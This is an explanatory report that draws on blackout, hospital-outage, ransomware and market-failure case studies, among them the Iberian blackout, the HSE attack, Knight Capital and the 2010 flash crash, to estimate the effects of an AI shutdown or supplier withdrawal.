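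Operators had been able to calm the earlier, slower oscillations, though their actions also raised the voltage. Spanish operators also used manual commands to connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Manual switching works when voltage rises over several minutes, but not over a few seconds. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, the final investigation found that a lack of automation played a role. Faster voltage control requires mostly conventional equipment, so this is an argument for more automation but not necessarily for AI.

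Human operators directed the restoration, using power from France and Morocco as well as black starts. In a black start, a power plant starts with its own batteries or generators and supplies a small, isolated part of the grid, called an island. Operators reconnect customers to the island in small blocks so that demand does not exceed the plant's output. Before joining two islands, they match the voltage, frequency and timing of the current on both sides.

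Spain had eight such islands by 3:30 pm. Staff had to repeat some of the first attempts because they failed, and some lines disconnected repeatedly. By 7 am the next day, 99.95% of Spanish demand was back, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator. The operators had to rebuild the grid, which is much harder than keeping it running, as they would have to do in an AI shutdown. However, they had working control systems, so the restoration does not show that people could have done it without SCADA.

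### Whether manual control is getting harder

The 2003 and 2025 blackouts suggest that people can control a grid by hand only while events unfold over minutes or hours. Modern grids can fail within seconds. In November 2025, a series of line failures cut power to about 250,000 customers in Wyoming and neighbouring states, some for up to 9.5 hours (WECC and NERC, *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance*, 2026). The grid lost more than 1 GW of demand and 4.5 GW of generation in less than six seconds (WECC, *Technical Session November 13 Wyoming Disturbance*, 2026).

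More wind, solar and battery power could shorten the time available. These sources connect through inverters, electronic devices that convert direct current to alternating current. Unlike a heavy spinning generator, most inverters do not automatically provide inertia, the stored energy that slows a change in frequency. Just after a power plant fails on an isolated grid, frequency falls at a rate of roughly

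rate = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power, S is the capacity of the connected generators and H is how many seconds their stored energy could supply full output. Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 30,000 MVA of generators loses 2,500 MW. If H is 4 seconds, frequency falls by 50 × 2,500 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30,000) = 0.52 Hz per second. At that rate it takes about 1.9 seconds to reach 49 Hz, where European grids start disconnecting customers automatically. If H is 2 seconds, it takes about 1 second.

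People react too slowly whether inertia is high or low, so lower inertia makes the job harder for automatic equipment but doesn't take a task away from people. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, rejects the claims that too little inertia or too much renewable energy caused the collapse in Spain. Voltage is the bigger concern for manual control. Operators used to manage it by switching a modest number of large devices, but they may not be able to switch equipment quickly enough if thousands of solar farms change output together.

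Rooftop solar panels are even harder to control by telephone than batteries and solar farms. Crews can disconnect the panels by opening the breaker that supplies the neighbourhood, but that also cuts off the customers' power.

Small solar systems also make restoration harder to plan. A neighbourhood might use 20 MW while its rooftop panels produce 8 MW, so the substation meter shows 12 MW before a blackout. When the power returns, the panels may wait several minutes before reconnecting. Until they do, the neighbourhood draws the full 20 MW from the grid, or more if many appliances start at once. An operator who had allowed for only 12 MW could overload a small black-start island. Staff can avoid this by recording how much solar is behind each substation and restoring smaller blocks on sunny days.

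Operators also need to know how their equipment will respond. Many small solar inverters in Spain disconnected because of high voltage on 28 April, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. The inverters were sensitive to high voltage on local networks even when the transmission grid was within its limits, so a control room that monitored only that grid could have missed the problem. The investigators had to get some of the data from the manufacturers.

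Manual control also depends on working telephones. The calls to FirstEnergy in 2003 got through, but its operators did not act on them in time. Communications networks can also fail when staff need them. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a transmission company that lost contact with several substations when its fibre-optic route failed during planned work on its microwave route. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* reports that participants in a continent-wide drill in November 2025 still saw a need for better communications systems and contact lists.

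Batteries can also help. They can respond to a fall in frequency within a fraction of a second, and some can start an isolated part of the grid without outside power. They are spreading quickly in North America, where battery growth roughly matched solar growth in 2025, according to Utility Dive. A battery with built-in frequency control can keep responding to frequency changes after its trading AI is switched off. But a crew cannot replace missing inverter software with manual control, so the owner needs a basic control program on site that works without the AI or a connection to its supplier.

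## Hospital computer outages and what happened to patients

Harm from a hospital computer failure can be hard to detect because some patients die in every large hospital even when its computers work. Researchers therefore have to compare deaths and delays during an outage with those at other times or in other hospitals. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outages of records, laboratory systems or telephones, rather than of AI alone.

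### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files, usually so that attackers can demand payment. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked attacks on 148 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Patient numbers fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack, depending on the type of care, and recovered within three weeks.

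To measure deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Such patients tend to be sicker than those whose stay has just ended, even when the computers work. The researchers therefore measured the same gap at comparison hospitals elsewhere in the state and subtracted it:

extra deaths = (Aₛ − Aₑ) − (Cₛ − Cₑ)

A is the in-hospital death rate at attacked hospitals, and C is the rate at comparison hospitals. The letter *s* marks patients still in hospital when the attack began, and *e* marks patients admitted in the previous five weeks whose stay had already ended.

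Before adjustment for patients' health, the gap was 2.77 percentage points at the comparison hospitals and 3.95 at the attacked ones, a difference of 1.18 points. Adjusting for age, illnesses and type of admission raised the difference to 1.27 points. The average death rate was 3.74%, so the adjusted difference is a rise of 34%, or about 13 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients in hospital when an attack began. When Neprash and colleagues instead used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group, they found a rise of 1.40 points on an average death rate of 3.64%, or 38%.

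*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 review of 59 studies by Straw, Kumar and colleagues, reports an estimate that hospital cyberattacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients in six years, or about one a month. The estimate leaves out younger patients and older people with private Medicare plans, so the full number was probably higher.

An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay contains some clues to the cause. In the first week, outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44% and ambulance arrivals fell by 26%. The number of clinicians at work did not change relative to other hospitals, but they had lost the systems they worked with.

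### The dispute over mortality

The draft bases the estimate on only 74 separate attacks, some of which hit several hospitals at once. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points for the main result, a relative increase of 11% to 57%. Without the two largest attacks, the estimate drops only slightly, to 1.15 points, but it is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

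The estimate also changed between versions. In the draft, the rise was 0.77 points, or 21%, which just missed the same threshold. The published version covers 148 hospitals instead of 163 and uses a more closely matched comparison group. The revised method is a reasonable improvement, but the change in the estimate shows how much the result depends on which hospitals the researchers choose for comparison.

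The draft found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients who would normally have gone home or to a hospice to die may have died in hospital instead, because arranging a discharge took longer. If so, part of the rise in hospital deaths is a change in where people died. The 30-day figures may also be too imprecise to show an effect.

Diverted ambulances make it harder to study patients who arrive after an attack has begun. In the draft, heart attacks, strokes and sepsis fell by 1.7 percentage points as a share of admissions in the first week. If the sickest patients go elsewhere, the attacked hospital's death rate will be lower than it would have been with its usual mix of patients. The main estimate avoids this problem because it includes only patients admitted before the attack, but it therefore doesn't cover the people in the diverted ambulances.

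Studies disagree about how attacks affect patients at nearby hospitals. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) cites an attack on four facilities after which emergency visits nearby rose by 15%. Straw and colleagues describe research on hospitals next to an attacked one, where survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5%. The 4.5% represents one survivor among 22 patients, so one or two more would have changed the result greatly. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals, a group that excludes new arrivals.

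British research on WannaCry, a ransomware attack that hit the National Health Service (NHS) in May 2017, is also inconsistent. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, with no difference in emergency department deaths. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* links the attack to a hospital mortality index that was 7.3 points higher in 2017. If 100 on this index means the expected number of deaths for the year, deaths during the one-week attack would have had to be nearly five times normal to cause that rise. A more likely explanation is that the hospitals with poorly protected computers had other problems too.

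The American result is the strongest of these because its comparison groups account for most of the obvious differences between patients. The increase in deaths is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Slower tests, fuller emergency departments and copying errors

Smaller studies show how an outage delays care. In *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) studied a 300-bed American hospital where ransomware shut down all the computer systems for about 48 hours in 2016. Gradual recovery took another 48 hours. The laboratory's analysers still worked, but staff had to copy orders and results by hand.

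Of 15 types of test, 11 took longer than usual during the outage and four appeared to be faster. The average delay across all types was 20 minutes, or 62%. Troponin, a blood test for heart attacks, took about twice as long, but that figure is based on only 35 recorded tests during the outage, compared with 1,183 in normal operation. The true delays were probably longer, because the recorded times end when the analyser finished and staff rarely wrote down when the result reached a doctor.

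In November 2017, three Swedish emergency departments lost their electronic health record (EHR) for a total of 96 hours when a breakdown followed a planned update. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms happened to be measuring workload there at the time, and reported on the outage in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (2019).

| Department | How staff tracked patients | Extra staff | Median time in department | Staff ratings showing high workload |
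|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Shared spreadsheet | A doctor, a nurse and an assistant nurse | 3 h 56 min, rising to 4 h 15 min | 28.5%, rising to 38.4% |
| Norrköping | No replacement | One junior doctor, daytime | 3 h 34 min, rising to 4 h 50 min | Too busy to collect them |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor to sort arrivals, daytime | 2 h 47 min, rising to 2 h 51 min | 22.9%, rising to 41% |

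The share of patients admitted to a ward did not change significantly in any of the departments. Norrköping, the only one with no substitute for its electronic patient list, had by far the longest delays. A spreadsheet or whiteboard probably helped the others, but Motala is also small enough for staff to see most of their patients. All three had a month's notice of the planned part of the outage, so an unexpected failure could be worse.

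Copying prescriptions onto paper introduces new errors. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) compared the paper drug charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions after an unplanned outage in a London intensive care unit. It found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, although pharmacists had double-checked the charts, if inconsistently. An AI shutdown would not cause copying errors of this kind.

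*Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a study in which patients exposed to an EHR outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards than other patients.

When the computers come back, staff have to enter the paper records. The three Swedish departments saw 1,065 patients during the outage. If each record took ten minutes to enter, the work would take 178 hours, or about 22 eight-hour shifts, while the wards are busy again. Wretborn and colleagues warn that copying the records could have introduced further errors. Josephson recommends including this step in outage exercises. A hospital that lost only AI would have little to enter, but it might have a queue of unread scans.

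### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Many hospitals lost systems on the same morning because they used the same supplier, though nobody had attacked them.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions on 19 July 2024 at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with available data, or 34%. The researchers had already been scanning hospitals' internet services every few hours to detect ransomware. One of their two methods normally detected about six failures a day across the country but detected 128 that day, so the CrowdStrike update almost certainly caused most of them.

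The researchers examined 1,098 disrupted services and judged that 239, or 22%, directly affected patients. These included systems for viewing scans, patient records and fetal monitor readings. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas, and 58 supported research. The rest were irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Of the hospital network services whose recovery the researchers could time, 58% were back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. Technicians had to repair each crashed computer in person.

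The study did not measure what happened to patients. The scans reached only systems visible from the internet, and doctors may have had other ways to see records when a system did not respond. Even so, the outage is a useful model of how disruption might spread if an AI supplier withdrew.

### Ireland's health service, 2021

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. On 18 March 2021 an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. According to the independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the attackers then spent eight weeks moving through the network before starting the ransomware at 1 am on Friday 14 May.

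To stop it spreading, the HSE switched off all of its computer systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones without notice. They used pen and paper, mobile phones, fax machines and in-person meetings instead. The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

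The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its technicians could not start with the most important ones. On 20 May the attackers published a key that unlocked the files, although the government had refused to pay. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) describes how technicians still had to load the decryption software onto each device, with the army's help. About half of the applications were working by 14 June, and 1,075 of 1,087 by 21 September. PwC concluded that recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key.

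Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, interviewed 36 staff in groups a few months after the attack. Many staff had only used computers, so experienced colleagues had to teach them to keep paper records. Backup copies contained basic patient data for only the last 7 to 15 days and soon became useless. Staff did not know which patients were due to attend, so they put notices on public websites asking people to telephone first and postponed low-risk patients' appointments.

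Radiotherapy was badly disrupted. The machines could not treat patients without their electronic plans, and staff could not look up whom to call. Clinicians rebuilt some very high-dose treatments from memory, and one said, "We literally had only our memories to rely on." Private hospitals took some of the patients whose treatment could not wait. When the public service reopened, staff treated patients every weekend for several weeks to make up for missed sessions. Interrupting radiotherapy can give tumour cells time to multiply, and Straw and colleagues cite reports on five Irish patients whose treatment was interrupted.

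Some staff worked more than 16 hours a day, and participants described the stress as worse than during the Covid-19 pandemic. Staff in services that still used paper records hardly noticed the attack, and those in some residential homes had more time to sit and talk with residents. The interviews with 36 people explain how care continued, but they cannot show how many patients were harmed.

The Irish case resembles an AI shutdown mainly in its length and national reach. A hospital that lost only AI would keep its patient records, but it might have the same gap between older and younger staff if its younger radiologists or pharmacists had never worked without AI.

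### A London laboratory supplier, 2024

On 3 June 2024, ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for several London hospitals, including King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'. The hospitals' own records still worked, but they lost a service from an outside supplier, so this case is closer to an AI withdrawal than the Irish one is.

Laboratory staff could still run many tests, but they had to deliver printed results to wards by hand or telephone them. They processed far fewer samples than usual, so hospitals limited blood tests to urgent cases. The two most affected hospital groups postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England, and full recovery took months.

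Matching blood for transfusion also slowed, so hospitals used more type O blood, which doctors can give to most patients without a full match. The national blood service had to appeal for type O donors. The fallback worked for each patient but used up a supply that hospitals across the country shared. An AI withdrawal could cause a similar shortage in radiology, where many hospitals might try to hire the same remote radiologists in the same week.

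Straw and colleagues report that the attack caused 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. King's College Hospital said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in that death. The 170 incidents are those that staff noticed and reported, so they don't measure how many more patients were harmed than in an ordinary summer.

### Surgical-robot failures

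Reports of surgical-robot failures mostly concern broken instruments and faulty hardware. A 2016 study led by Homa Alemzadeh analysed 10,624 reports about robotic surgery that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received between 2000 and 2013. They included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. In 7.3% of all the reports, the surgical team switched to a method without the robot, and in 3.1% it interrupted the operation to restart the system.

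These percentages are not failure rates, because the FDA's database does not record how many operations went well and so provides no reliable total to divide by. Manufacturers must report serious events they learn about, but surgeons report voluntarily and may not mention a fault they fixed quickly. Publicity or a lawsuit can also prompt many late reports of past events. A reported death was not necessarily caused by the robot.

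Studies of surgery give better rates because the researchers know how many operations took place. In a 2008 study of 8,240 robotic prostate operations at 11 institutions, 34 (0.4%) had a critical equipment failure. The teams cancelled 24 of these before starting and switched to operating without the robot in the other 10, or about one in 800 operations. A 2009 study of 1,797 operations at a South Korean hospital also counted smaller faults and found 43 (2.4%), but only three led to a switch. Both studies predate the current robots, so today's rates may differ.

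Surgeons convert to open surgery much more often for medical reasons, such as bleeding or a tumour they cannot reach. In ROLARR, an international trial of rectal cancer surgery published in 2017, they converted 8.1% of the robotic operations. Teams therefore practise conversion mostly on difficult cases, and that experience would help if a robot failed. None of these studies measured the effect of losing AI guidance.

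### Which harms an AI shutdown would share

The cases suggest a fairly clear division between harm from missing information and harm from slower reading and checking. An AI shutdown would also cause harm by slowing reading and checking, but it would mostly avoid the harm from missing information.

| Harm during outages | Main cause | If only AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted radiotherapy | No treatment plans or patient lists | Existing plans still work, new ones may take longer to prepare |
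| Wrong drug or missed allergy | Copying to paper, no record to check | Record and table-based checks remain, some unusual errors get through |
| Late laboratory results | Orders and results copied by hand | Normal in most laboratories |
| Late response to an emergency | Pagers and telephones down | Telephones work, but automatic AI alerts stop |
| Late reading of scans | No access to images or earlier scans | Images available, but urgent findings may wait longer |

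Scans are the most important overlap between hospital computer outages and the loss of AI. Straw and colleagues describe a breast-imaging unit whose radiologists lost access to screening mammograms during a cyberattack, and which missed the 30-day legal limit for giving women their results. If a screening programme used AI in place of a second reader, switching off the AI could create a similar backlog even if radiologists could still see every image. Even a few hours' delay matters when a scan is for a suspected brain bleed.

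Nobody has separated the deaths in the ransomware study by cause, so there is no sound way to estimate what fraction of the 34% rise an AI shutdown would reproduce. The fraction would probably be small today, because the attacked hospitals lost many other systems too. It could grow if hospitals employed fewer radiologists and pharmacists because AI was doing part of their work, whereas the attacked American hospitals still had their usual number of clinicians in the first week.

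## Market and clearing outages and how trading continued

Exchanges record every order to a fraction of a second, so investigators can reconstruct a market failure much more precisely than a hospital failure. None of the best-known market failures was a loss of AI. Some disabled an exchange or a settlement system, which an AI shutdown would leave running. Others removed automated traders from a market that was still working, which is closer to what an AI shutdown would do.

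### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about 10% of trading in American shares, began sending unintended orders. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

The program was a router, which splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When 212 customer orders activated Power Peg in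 2012, the eighth server kept sending orders to exchanges even after those customer orders had been filled.

The router completed more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. For 37 of the companies, Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading volume and the share price moved by more than 10%.

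Knight lacked several controls. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved strangely. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Staff had to watch for problems on a screen that showed positions without their limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them.

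Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse because those servers then started running Power Peg too. A firm that plans to replace a failed AI with its previous program could make the same mistake. The old program is a safe fallback only if the firm has recently tested it with its current systems.

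Testing a fallback system also carries risk. After a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks was still using test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a similar problem in January 2023, when a configuration mistake in its disaster-recovery system disrupted the opening auctions. This caused trading pauses in 84 securities and thousands of cancelled trades, and NYSE agreed to pay $9 million, according to Bloomberg's *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil* (2026). After a drill, a firm needs to confirm that the fallback is off before normal trading starts.

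Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight was one firm, and other brokers carried on trading. On 6 May 2010, many automated traders cut back or stopped trading at the same time. American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes, then recovered most of the loss in less than half an hour.

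The official account comes from the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it. At 2:32 pm Eastern Time, on a day when worries about European debt had already unsettled the market, a fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

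This rule made the program sell faster as the market became busier. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next, and if volume doubled, it would try to sell 9,000. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold positions only briefly, bought some of the contracts and then traded them repeatedly among themselves. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts.

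By 2:45:28 pm, buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at CME then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and CME restarted trading with an auction. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

Prices of individual shares were disrupted for longer. Many firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check whether the data were correct and how much risk the firm had taken on. Some market makers quoted wider prices, and others left the market altogether. With so few buyers, shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm,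 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The official report also contains rare evidence on manual fallback in a fast market. Some firms switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, and they could keep up with only some of the shares they normally traded.

The 2010 flash crash is the best available model of what might happen if many market makers lost their AI in the same minute, because the exchanges kept matching orders throughout. But the programs were only paused in 2010, and their owners could restart them within minutes, which market makers that had lost their AI supplier could not do. On the other hand, the 2010 market lacked single-stock halts, which exchanges introduced after the crash.

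### The dispute over what caused it

If automated traders caused the crash by withdrawing, a sudden loss of trading AI could cause another. But if they withdrew because prices were already collapsing, an AI shutdown on a quiet day should be much less dangerous.

The official report put the large sale first and the withdrawal second. In its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010), CME Group objected to part of this account, describing the 75,000 contracts as genuine hedging and maintaining that its markets had functioned properly all day. CME had an interest in defending its market, but nobody has shown that its matching engine failed.

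Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes during the crash as they had on the three days before, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour. The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, although the fund company wanted to sell 75,000. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues had concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse.

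In 2015 American authorities blamed part of the 2010 flash crash on spoofing by Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. Aldrich and colleagues examined every change in the E-mini order book to the millisecond. Most of Sarao's orders were far from the current price, where orders had little or no effect on later prices. They considered it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and found the regulators' earlier explanation consistent with their data. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, an offence that does not require causing a crash.

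Another explanation concerns the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy E-minis when they are cheap and sell an equivalent fund on the stock exchanges, which lets a seller in Chicago reach buyers in New York. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Yueshen describes his research with Albert Menkveld, which found that this link broke down just before prices collapsed. They estimate that dealing mostly with buyers in one market cost the fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. Yueshen still says the true cause of the crash is not understood. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* also found that splitting trade among many venues helped explain the extreme price moves.

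Even the effect of the five-second pause is disputed. Prices recovered almost immediately afterwards, and the official report gives the pause much of the credit. But Aldrich and colleagues found that trade reports for the equivalent fund had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label the reports as late. The labels may have brought traders back by showing them which prices were old, but the study leaves open whether the pause, the labels or both were responsible.

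These explanations are mostly compatible, since a very large sale could have overwhelmed traders with little capacity and then broken the link between markets. The 6,000-contract figure is probably the most useful for judging an AI shutdown, because the high-frequency traders and market makers could absorb only a small part of the sale even while they were all trading. Losing them would make a large sale more damaging, but the evidence from 2010 does not suggest that their absence alone would make prices collapse.

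### Canada's fee on messages

In April 2012, during a calmer period, Canada's market regulator began to charge firms partly by the number of messages they sent to exchanges, including new orders, changes and cancellations. The charge fell most heavily on high-frequency traders, which send many messages for each trade they complete. The economists Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that messages fell by about 30% and the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 9%.

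A 3-cent gap between the bid and ask prices of a $50 share would have grown to 3.27 cents. An investor who buys immediately pays the middle price plus about half the gap, so the extra cost would be about 0.135 cents a share, or $1,350 on a $50 million order for a million shares.

The regulator chose the date, so the fee was not a response to a market crisis, which makes it easier to separate the effects of automated trading from those of falling prices. However, anything else that changed in Canadian markets that month could have affected the result. The fee also left every firm's software intact. Firms could stop sending the messages that were worth least to them and keep the rest, whereas an AI shutdown would remove the valuable ones too, so multiplying the 9% would not show what would happen if all the messages stopped.

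The gap widened in the Canadian study but narrowed slightly in He's study of ChatGPT outages. This is probably because Canada's fee discouraged traders who quote prices for others, while ChatGPT's users were mostly small investors who accepted the prices on offer.

### Exchange halts in New York, Tokyo and Chicago

When an exchange itself stops, trading can continue only if people have somewhere else to do it.

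| Exchange and date | Length of halt | Main alternatives | What traders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 8 July 2015 | 3 hours 38 minutes | Other exchanges selling the same shares | Moved, and total volume stayed normal |
| Tokyo, 1 October 2020 | Whole trading day | Small private trading systems, share-index futures in Osaka | Mostly waited |
| CME, 27–28 November 2025 | About 10 hours | Few for the main futures, some related markets | Mostly waited |

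NYSE suspended trading at 11:32 am because of an internal technical fault and reopened at 3:10 pm. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) found that total trading in NYSE-listed shares that day was well within the normal range for the year. Other exchanges took the business. NYSE handled 6.12% of American share volume that day, according to the Reuters report *NYSE trading resumes after three hour outage*, compared with about 13.4% in the previous month. Its share stayed low even after it reopened. Trading elsewhere cost slightly more, because the gap between buying and selling prices was wider than usual for over an hour, especially for shares in smaller companies.

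Traders could switch exchanges because American shares trade on about a dozen of them, and large brokers are already connected to most. The trades all settle through the same clearing house, so an investor who buys a share on one exchange can sell it on another.

Tokyo had much less spare capacity. A storage device in the exchange's trading system developed a memory fault, and the automatic switch to a second device failed because of an incorrect setting. The exchange could have restarted the system that day, but brokers had already sent orders, and many would not have known which were still valid after a restart. After consulting brokers, the exchange stayed closed. Private trading systems normally handled only a small part of Japanese share trading and could not replace it. Exchanges in Nagoya, Fukuoka and Sapporo also stopped because they used Tokyo's system. In November 2024 Tokyo extended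 its trading day by 30 minutes, partly to allow more time to reopen after a failure.

The CME halt began in a data centre near Chicago that CME had sold to CyrusOne in 2016 and then rented. Workers had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system overloaded, and the temperature inside rose above 38°C. CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 am Central Time on 27 November, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). More than 16 hours later, CME told traders that its markets had halted.

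CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it, because the information it had at the time suggested the fault would be brief (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*). Trading in futures on oil, gold, share indices and American interest rates stopped for about 10 hours. A future bought on CME exists only in the records of CME's clearing house, so a trader cannot close the position by selling on another exchange. Some investors traded US Treasury bonds instead of Treasury futures, but one fund manager called the bond market "noticeably thinner and wider". When CME reopened, some market makers held back until they were sure the fault was fixed.

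CyrusOne has since added backup cooling, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). More cooling would not help CME decide when to switch sites. A firm would face the same decision if its AI supplier promised that service would return shortly. The firm could set a time limit beforehand, perhaps 30 minutes for a trading model, after which staff start the fallback whatever the supplier expects.

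A legal duty to have a backup does not guarantee a usable one. NYSE and two affiliated exchanges agreed in 2018 to pay $14 million over several failures. The SEC (2018) said the case included the first charge under Regulation SCI, for breaking the regulation's rule on business continuity and disaster recovery.

An AI shutdown would leave exchanges open, so traders would not need to move to another one. Moving would not help much if the missing firms were market makers, because the same firms quote prices on many exchanges. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) compares the NYSE halt with a halt at another American exchange in the same week. Trading conditions worsened across the market when NYSE lost its designated market makers, which have a formal duty to keep quoting in particular shares, but did not change when the other exchange lost its voluntary ones.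 Regulators worried about a loss of AI could therefore start by asking designated market makers which suppliers they depend on and how they would quote without those suppliers.

### The attacks on ION and ICBC

Firms also have to process each trade after the exchange has matched it. On 31 January 2023, ransomware disabled software that ION supplied to many of the brokers that handle futures and options for clients. Exchanges and central counterparties kept working, but the affected brokers lost the program that assigned each trade to the right client, updated the client's position and helped calculate the margin owed. Their staff had to do this work with spreadsheets and manual entries, and some brokers fell days behind. ION began to reconnect its customers the following week.

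The disruption also delayed official statistics. The CFTC publishes a weekly report on the futures that different kinds of traders hold, using data from brokers. It could not publish the report due on 3 February because some brokers could not send accurate data on time. Publication resumed on 24 February, and the CFTC needed several more weeks to work through the missed reports. During that time, investors and regulators had only outdated data on traders' holdings.

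The ION outage is the closest financial case to an AI supplier's withdrawal, since many firms lost the same service on the same day through no fault of their own. But losing only the AI would create much less manual work. Suppose a broker processes 500,000 trades a day, a rules-based program matches 99% of them, and AI resolves the remaining 5,000. Without the AI, staff would have those 5,000 trades to examine, compared with all 500,000 if the broker lost its whole processing system, as ION's customers did.

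In November 2023 ransomware hit the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China's (ICBC's) New York brokerage unit, which settled US Treasury trades for hedge funds and other investors. The unit disconnected its affected systems, and other firms cut their links to it to protect themselves. Bloomberg reported that a messenger carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. Customers sent new trades through other brokers. ICBC said the unit had cleared the Treasury trades made on the day of the attack and the next day's short-term loans backed by Treasuries.

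Because the unit could not settle trades normally, it reportedly owed $9 billion for a time to BNY Mellon, the bank that settles most Treasury trades, and its Chinese parent had to provide money to repay the debt. Extra staff could not have covered the cash shortfall, but a firm that had lost only AI would still be able to settle its trades.

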